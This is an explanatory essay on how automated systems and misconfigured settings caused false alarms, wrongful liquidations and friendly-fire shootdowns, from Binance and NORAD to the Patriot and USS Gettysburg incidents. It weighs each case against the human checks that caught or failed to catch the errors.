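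Binance, the largest crypto exchange, accepted as collateral a token called USDe, which its issuer designed to stay close to a dollar. Binance valued it using prices from its own market. As buyers disappeared there, USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Two other tokens, which represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and SOL, also fell far below the value of those holdings. Binance's software then liquidated the positions of customers whose collateral would have been sufficient at the prices on other markets.

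One reason to use a local price is that an exchange may have to sell seized collateral on its own market. A better price elsewhere doesn't help if the exchange can't get the tokens there in time. But in a panic, a single market can run out of buyers for reasons unrelated to a token's value. Binance later paid affected customers about $283 million and said it would take the tokens' redemption value into account.

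Binance denied that the three tokens had set off the wider crash. It said the market reached its low at about 21:20 Coordinated Universal Time and the tokens fell severely after 21:36. Binance had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but if its times are right, the faulty valuations cannot have started the general fall, although they could still have added to the liquidations on Binance.

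### A wrong price in a lending protocol

A lending protocol is a program that makes loans against crypto collateral. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. The program has no direct access to market prices, so it reads them from a feed called an oracle. If a loan grows too large relative to its collateral, the program lets anyone repay part of it and take some of the collateral at a discount. Independent traders run software that searches for these opportunities and competes to take them first.

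A misconfigured feed can therefore cause liquidations even when no market price has moved. Suppose a borrower has collateral worth $100,000 and a loan of $94,000, and the protocol permits loans up to 95% of the collateral's value. The loan is $1,000 under the limit. If a wrong setting makes the feed report a price 3% too low, the collateral is valued at $97,000, the limit drops to $92,150, and the loan can be liquidated. The traders who liquidate it are following the rules and have no reason to check whether the feed is right.

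How many loans such an error affects depends on how close borrowers are to the limit. A loan of $50,000 against the same collateral would be unaffected. Limits as high as 95% make sense only where the prices of the collateral and the borrowed asset normally move together, for example when someone borrows ether against a token that represents ether plus accumulated interest. Borrowers see little risk in going close to the limit because the two prices seldom diverge, but a small error in the price feed makes them diverge immediately.

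A safeguard can itself cause a bad price. Designers may cap how fast the reported value of an interest-earning token can grow, to stop anyone from inflating its price. The cap is calculated from a starting value and a starting date. If an update combines an old value with a new date, the cap allows for too little growth, and the feed replaces the correct price with a lower one. Each number can be valid by itself, so a check for impossible values would not catch the mismatch.

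An error in the other direction hurts lenders, since borrowers can take out more than their collateral is worth and never repay. Either way, the damage is hard to reverse. After the flash crash, American exchanges canceled the trades priced at least 60% away from earlier prices, but a lending protocol usually has no one who can cancel a completed liquidation. Its operators can correct the feed and compensate the borrowers, but the collateral stays with whoever took it.

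## False alarms at missile-warning and civil-alert centres

Officers who receive a missile warning can usually check it against other information, whereas a lending program that receives a wrong price has nothing to compare it with. In 1979 and 1980, such checks allowed officers to recognize several false reports of a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States. In Hawaii in 2018, an official could warn the whole state of an attack without anyone else's agreement, and did so by mistake.

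### From sensors to command posts

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, collected data from satellites and radars around the world in an underground complex at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes a system of 84 computers. One part worked out what the sensors had detected, and another sent the results as messages to command posts in both countries. GAO considered this communications segment the most critical part because everything passed through it.

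Three American command posts received the messages: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon; and its backup in Maryland. An error at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex could reach all three at once. But Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that some data bypassed NORAD. The satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors and the Pave Paws radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles also reported directly to the three posts. The radars that would be the first to detect missiles from Soviet territory reported only to NORAD.

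Officers discussed doubtful data in conference calls at three levels. Duty officers held the first, a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. The president would have joined the third, a missile attack conference, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

The lower-level calls were routine, because satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also react to other sources of heat. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 display conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. They held another 147, about one every four days, about detections that might have threatened North America. Officers had to judge these detections quickly, since a missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes and one from a submarine could take less time.

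### November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack entered the live warning system while NORAD was testing software. The system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

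The false attack was convincing because its designers had meant it to look real. According to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, forwarded by a White House aide (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*), officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the attack did not match the sensor data. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's screens. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

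By then ten fighters had taken off. The airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president on board. Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Brown's memo is the only one of these accounts written at the time, but he was also defending the system to the president. A preliminary warning to missile crews might not have counted as a formal change of alert.

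NORAD knew the danger of testing on its main computers. Briefers cited by the National Security Archive said that it had asked for a separate test computer and that its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility. Knight's loss in 2011 also happened because test data was used in live trading.

Brown assured Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning everyone concerned had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the system as real twice in two days. On March 5, 1980, the computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as a real one. On March 6, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position during a test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that everyone involved in the second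 test had received 72 hours' notice and was on an open voice line. Because of these new precautions, they recognized the error at once and no forces moved.

### June 3 and 6, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent circuit in the communications equipment began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, which turned line checks into warnings of 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

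The false alarm first appeared on May 28, for six seconds, and nobody reacted. On June 3, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and then 200. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no sign of an attack. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. It took this precaution even on doubtful data because bombers still on the ground might not survive a real attack.

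Twelve minutes after the first false display, missiles also began to appear on the Pentagon's screens. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the screens soon showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so they did not help locate the fault. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to others, just as Knight did not check its router's output against its input.

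The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also signalled Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

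*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) records that NORAD put its computers back into their June 3 configuration to find the fault. It had added software meant to stop false data, but when the fault returned on the afternoon of June 6, the software missed it. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. Seven months after a test had caused the November alarm, engineers were again looking for a fault on the live system, because the separate test facility would not open until September. After the June 6 alert, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

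NORAD's simplest repair, and probably its most effective, was to check its lines with ordinary communications tests instead of blank attack warnings. A stray digit could no longer make a line check look like an attack warning. NORAD also added a display of outgoing messages and software to compare them with the original data. SAC told its duty officers to check NORAD's warnings against direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Changing the test messages did not depend on a correct diagnosis of the fault. This mattered because, as Brown told Carter in July, NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again.

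One false alarm nearly reached President Carter. In a 1996 memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him about a 3 a.m. call. An aide, William Odom, reported 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom said that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this call to November 1979 in its 2012 collection, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely because the hour fits and because Odom, quoted in a later Archive posting, said he had monitored the June 3 conference call and found it "eerie." But Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November better, and his account is secondhand.

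### The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983

In the American cases, the computers produced false warnings although the sensors were working correctly. On the night of September 26, 1983, however, the Soviet warning satellites themselves signaled an attack by one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite control center near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

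Petrov's reasons are known mainly from his recollections in interviews from the 1990s and later, years after the event. He said he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles himself, and his recollections cannot show what his superiors would have done if he had reported the alarm as a real attack.

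The lack of radar detections was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, because ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Petrov had to rely partly on his idea of what an attack would look like. Such reasoning would not have helped in November 1979, when the simulation showed the kind of mass attack that officers expected. It could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack by a few missiles.

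### Hawaii, January 13, 2018

American missile warnings go to trained officers who can question them, whereas public alerts go straight to people's phones. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency could issue public alerts through the Emergency Alert System for radio and television and Wireless Emergency Alerts for mobile phones.

On January 13, 2018, the midnight shift at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran a missile drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor had heard about the drill only minutes earlier and thought it was for the midnight staff, so nobody was supervising the day shift. The drill began with a recording that included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill," according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), Senate testimony from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert networks.

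Other warning officers understood that it was an exercise, but the one at the alert terminal selected a live alert. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" According to FCC staff, the officer clicked "yes," believing the threat was real. That explanation comes from the officer's written statement, and investigators could not test it because the officer refused to speak to them. If it is true, the prompt was useless, because a confirmation box can catch an accidental click but won't stop someone who believes that missiles are coming.

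The alert went out at 8:07 a.m. with an instruction to seek immediate shelter. The four national phone companies and most broadcasters relayed it within seconds. Neither the phone companies nor the broadcasters can question an alert, and during a real attack any delay could lead to deaths. Some broadcasters failed to relay the message because they had not set their equipment to forward it automatically. This misconfiguration reduced the reach of the false alarm, but they still had to correct it because it would also have blocked a real warning.

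U.S. Pacific Command, which was responsible for telling the state about a real missile, quickly verified that there was no threat, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. But the agency's checklist did not explain how to correct a false alert. At 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert, the agency first announced on social media that the alarm was false, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. Many people who had received the warning on their phones would not have seen this announcement. The governor did not repeat it on Twitter until 8:24 because, he said, he did not know his password (MPR News, 2018). A correction went out over the two alert networks at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

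The independent check in Hawaii worked, but staff didn't have to use it before sending the alert and had no prepared way to act on it afterwards. McGinnis concluded that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only the sender had misunderstood the drill. The agency soon adopted a two-person rule for tests and real missile warnings, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

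### Did the checks work?

Brown found the 1979 alarm reassuring overall and wrote to Carter that "the system corrects errors" before they cascade dangerously. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the machines had produced false information, people had judged it correctly, and the United States had not been close to nuclear war. *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, a later opinion piece by Huessy, uses the senators' findings to reject the claim that the alarms nearly led to war.

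The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to nuclear weapons. As the National Security Archive summarizes his argument, the alarms were symptoms of serious flaws in the command system's design and might have ended much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, which in Sagan's view kept them from learning about the organization's failings.

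The speed of the officers' judgments supports Brown, as does the change in response between the alarms. NORAD launched ten fighters in November and none in June. Starting the bombers' engines only prepared the aircraft to escape, and sending them to bomb the Soviet Union would have required many more decisions by senior leaders.

But June 3 also shows how redundancy can cause problems. NORAD's screens received data by a separate route, so the fault did not affect them, but the people best placed to find it could not see it. The conference meant to calm everyone led to an aircraft taking off. For missiles launched from Soviet territory, the other command posts had only the satellites as a direct check, because the relevant radars reported through NORAD.

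If the 147 possibly threatening detections came at random times over those 18 months, the chance of Sagan's coincidence, a detection during a particular 33-minute alarm, was roughly 1 in 160. A single detection would not have confirmed a report of 200 missiles, but officers could no longer have said that the sensors showed nothing. In a crisis, the coincidence would be more likely because both sides might move forces or test missiles more often, and officers would also be more ready to believe in an attack.

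The record of correct judgments is also short. Between November 1979 and June 1980, officers recognized all six false alarms caused by test data or the faulty circuit. Even if they misjudged one such alarm in ten on average, they would have had a better than even chance of getting all six right. Brown's later statement that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action went well beyond this evidence. In 1985 GAO testified that the earlier alarms had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions," and its review that year found that false events were continuing (GAO).

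Both readings leave out the opposite danger, a failure to respond properly to a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion at the command posts even after officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion. SAC's new instruction to check the sensors first made false alerts less likely, but checking also took up some of the few minutes the bombers had to escape.

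### Human control of launch decisions

The warning system's protection against false alarms depended on people having the final say. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that American planners weakened this protection in the late 1970s by adding an option to launch while an attack was still on its way. That left less time to confirm that the attack was real. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for use if, for example, nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost. A few officers in a bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles.

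In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 commitment covers only the decision itself, so it would not apply to a warning system that wrongly reported incoming missiles to the president. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people made every decision about the nuclear forces, but the information they received was wrong.

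## Operating modes and workarounds in air defence and ship control

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, nuclear missiles would have launched only if people had ordered it. Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air defense missile system, can fire automatically unless somebody stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. In the F/A-18 case, an officer meant only to have the launchers made ready, but in the mode the batteries were using, a ready launcher would fire by itself.

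### Authorizing and vetoing

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch the radar picture. Its computer sorts whatever the radar detects into types, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars). A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an officer there called the tactical director gives them orders.

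John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

Semi-automatic and automatic modes differ only when the operator does not act in time. If the operator is confused or too slow, a semi-automatic battery holds its fire and an automatic one shoots.

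Which of these is safer depends on how many of the "missiles" on the screen are real. Let R be the number of real missiles and F the number of false ones, and let m be the harm done by a missile that gets through and a the harm done by a mistaken launch. If crews miss the same share of decisions on real and false targets, that share cancels out, and automatic mode does less harm when

Rm > Fa

Suppose crews fail to decide in time on 30% of targets, and nine targets are real missiles and two are friendly aircraft. Semi-automatic mode then lets through 2.7 missiles on average, while automatic mode fires at 0.6 friendly aircraft. Automatic mode is better unless a mistaken launch is more than 4.5 times as bad as a missile getting through. But if there are 200 false targets, automatic mode produces 60 mistaken launches to stop the same 2.7 missiles.

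Patriot's designers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where few friendly objects would have been in the way. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army's guidance was not to use that mode.

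The Army changed how it operated Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, when it used the system against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to direct every step. According to Hawley, apparent success in that war made the Army complacent. He warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

A person with a veto must watch for a rare failure in a machine that usually works, a job that Bainbridge thought people do badly. Major General Michael Vane was the commander at Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defense crews. After the 2003 accidents, he asked how to keep those crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

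Requiring authorization is not enough if the operator approves whatever the computer recommends. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, regardless of the mode selected.

### The Tornado, March 22, 2003

Over 30 days in 2003, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot batteries were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries engaged all nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success. The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for a campaign with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

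Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,000. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so two of the 11, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. As with Citigroup's warnings, a small error rate produces a large share of false alarms when real threats are rare.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into the first loss. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, and the crew fired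 in what they believed was self-defense.

The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado's transponder had answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The coalition also used a second, unencrypted identification mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Loading them might not have helped, since a complete power failure could have stopped the transponder from replying in either mode.

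The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought this might explain the missing codes. Without the equipment, the crew also could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

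The computer's broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were another weakness. Its programmers had written them to cover many models from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The broad setting was defensible for a system that might be used anywhere, but nobody had narrowed it for this war.

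Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its path was changing. Hawley says less than ten seconds. They may be counting from different moments, but the difference matters because a minute might have been enough to ask the neighboring battery what it could see.

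In the Ministry's account, the crew decided to launch, so they seem to have authorized the shot rather than failed to veto it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the people approving the launch had the same wrong information as the computer. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) lists requirements for preventing such accidents, including a second way to identify aircraft when the main one fails.

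### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode rather than switching the batteries to semi-automatic, and put the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready again.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
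| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires only if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

The workaround was sound as long as the launchers stayed on standby, but it changed the effect of the order to ready them. In semi-automatic mode, the crew still has to authorize a launch after readying the launchers, whereas in automatic mode, with a target already on the screen, readying them is the last step before firing.

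Shortly after midnight on April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relates Central Command's summary of what followed. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported the aircraft to battalion headquarters, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was the target, and each report made the others more credible.

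The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

Hawley's explanation of the target also differs from the official summary. He says interference between radars created a false missile track. The Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker searched for a missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18, which happened to be in the area. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

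*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Dallas television station CBS 11, supports Hawley's version of the order. Riggs's unnamed sources said that the headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers up to operate, which "cocked the gun" for an automatic launch of two missiles. The crew could have pressed a key to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. According to Central Command's summary, however, the headquarters ordered the launch itself. The two orders would have looked much the same from outside, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so no recording can settle which one was given.

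### The case for and against the tactical director

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles after launch, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning a clear case of hindsight bias. He thought the crews in both accidents had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

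Hawley's 2007 report, which draws on the official inquiries, provides good evidence for this. Patriot units had a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training was mostly rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key positions. The Army's own board called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) quotes a Patriot platoon leader who complained that in the crowded practice battles, "all it trains you to do is just react."

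The Army also had earlier warnings that it did not pass on. Riggs, who was traveling with a Patriot battalion before the invasion, repeatedly saw false missiles on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had experienced false tracks before the war, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

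Riggs's sources described another battery, about 100 miles to the south, whose crew did question the computer. Its screen showed White's wingman as a missile. The officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the wingman survived. The next day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with headquarters. Its officers had the authority to fire but held back because they did not trust the system. These crews had more time or more reason for doubt than the tactical director, but they show that officers could still exercise judgment despite their training.

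NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not specify them. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The best argument against the tactical director is that he should have known which mode his batteries were in. But the standby arrangement was at most 11 days old, and it made safety depend on his remembering a setting when he was most likely to forget it. Hawley had been warning about automatic mode since 1992, so he had reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right. Still, his explanation covers how an officer could start an engagement without intending to, and the reprimand does not.

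### Isolated batteries and shared mistakes

Automatic mode was one of three main problems that the Defense Science Board identified. The board also found that the encrypted identification system, Mode IV, had "performed very poorly," as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The third problem was that air defense systems shared far less data than people assumed, so a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone." The board recommended more operator control, repairs to the identification system, better links between air defense units, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

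The Tornado case in particular is poor evidence against centralization. A well-connected headquarters could have supplied the missing codes and a wider view of the airspace. Better links would also have made it easier to warn every unit about the false tracks in Jordan.

In the F/A-18 case, however, the batteries were connected, which helped convince everyone that the missile was real. The operators treated the second battery's report as independent evidence, but it probably was not, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software and their radars could interfere with each other. A second report that shares the first one's errors confirms little. Connecting a battery to other Patriots helps less than connecting it to a system that identifies aircraft differently.

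According to Hawley, after the second accident the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, unless its controllers specifically approved. There is often no time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. The National Interest's *Fact* reports that commanders also barred crews from putting launchers on fully automatic. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so it is unknown how much harm these restrictions would have done.

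Later improvements did not remove the problem. The Army rewrote the software and tried giving the decision to fire to a larger team at battalion headquarters, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough. When these changes were tested in an operational exercise, Hawley still saw simulated attacks on friendly aircraft far too often and found that the crews were again inadequately trained. He does not conclude that the Army should abandon automatic operation, because he argues that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who trust the system too little.

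### Flight 752, January 8, 2020

An isolated unit with a wrong setting can do great harm even if no central system spreads the error. On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off from Tehran, and killed all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles, and its air defenses were expecting retaliation.

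According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation investigators published in March 2021, the crew of the unit, a mobile missile launcher with its own radar, had not properly realigned it with north after it changed position. The directions it displayed were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the coordination center. The operator then fired, although the rules did not allow firing without reaching the center.

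If that account is correct, the disaster combined a misconfiguration, isolation and an override. An operator had to authorize the launch, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. The rules required the operator to get approval from the center first, but nothing in the launcher prevented the operator from firing without it.

Misalignment cannot explain everything, because it would rotate the airliner's position on the display but leave its height and speed unchanged. The operator could still have noticed that the target was climbing. The investigators also had to rely on Iran's armed forces for information about what happened inside the unit, and those forces had denied responsibility for three days.

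A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government reported in June 2021 that it found no evidence of a premeditated attack. But it criticized Iran for offering little proof of its account, and for focusing on the operator and neglecting senior officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners during a military alert. A month earlier, in a civil case that Iran did not defend, an Ontario judge had ruled that the shooting was probably intentional. The families' association also rejects the explanation of human error. Outsiders cannot confirm even the misalignment without access to the unit's records and crew.

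### USS Gettysburg, December 22, 2024

Identification and data-sharing equipment failed again in the Red Sea in 2024. The American cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for defending the carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships around it against drone and missile attacks by the Houthi movement in Yemen. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time, the cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s as they came in to land. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

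The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data network that showed ships and aircraft one another's positions, had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours on the evening of the accident. The ship's identification friend or foe system had also broken down repeatedly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the identification system was failing that night.

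The ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They labeled the two jets "unknown" and then identified them as anti-ship missiles. A missing reply is evidence that an aircraft may be hostile only if the identification system is working, and the crew had no reason to discount it if they thought the system worked. Citigroup's trader had the same difficulty with a value field that had lost its price data.

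The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. Even after a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us," the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

Isolation from the carrier group and too little joint training made these failures more dangerous. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident, and it took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, group cohesion and, on the cruiser, "forceful backup" (people willing to challenge a mistake), but does not mention the equipment.

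That summary omits what Navy officers told reporters, which was that the identification problem was not confined to the Gettysburg or even to cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system its warships share. Scharre feared this kind of common flaw in identical weapons, although here it misled people who still made the decision to fire. The investigators held the captain responsible because he could have known about the faulty equipment and allowed for it, but they also found that action at several levels could have prevented the accident.

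### USS Yorktown and USS John S. McCain

A wrong setting can also disable a ship outside combat. In September 1997 the cruiser Yorktown lost propulsion off the coast of Virginia. The Navy was using the cruiser to test the Smart Ship program, which linked the machinery controls through a computer network so that fewer sailors could run the ship.

In 1998, the trade newspaper Government Computer News quoted a Navy memo on the cause. A system administrator had typed a zero into a database field, and a program tried to divide by it. The resulting database overflow brought down the consoles on the network, including those that controlled the engines. The ship drifted for about two hours and 45 minutes, according to the Navy's Atlantic Fleet.

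Parts of the story are still disputed. A civilian engineer who worked for the fleet told the newspaper that the Yorktown had to be towed into port, which the fleet denied. Some critics blamed the Windows NT operating system, but others pointed out that the application should have rejected a zero or handled the division safely. Either way, the wrong setting did so much damage because one program's failure could spread to controls that did not need the database. The fleet said its remedy was to train administrators to bypass the bad field and change the value, which would help only with errors they recognized.

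The crew of the destroyer John S. McCain lost control of the ship in a different way on August 21, 2017, in the busy Singapore Strait. They did not know which console was steering, although the ship's computers were working. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, described the sequence of events in a 2019 report.

The crew was steering the ship in backup manual mode, which the captain preferred because he thought it gave more direct control. In this mode, one console could take over steering without confirmation at the other. When the helmsman struggled to manage course and speed together, the captain ordered the crew to transfer engine control to a neighboring console. A sailor unintentionally transferred steering control as well.

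The helmsman then found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering. The rudder had returned to the center, and the ship began to turn left. The crew tried to slow down, but the controls for the two propellers were not linked, so at first only the left one slowed, which turned the ship further left. About three minutes after the transfer, the destroyer crossed the path of the tanker Alnic MC and the two collided. Ten sailors died.

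The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate bridge procedures. Some of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from another ship with different steering controls. The board listed backup manual mode as a contributing cause. The captain's choice of that mode was an expedient override, since it removed a safeguard against accidental transfers for control he considered more dependable. As with the Patriot launchers, an action that was harmless in one mode had a different result in another, and the display did not make this obvious to people under pressure.

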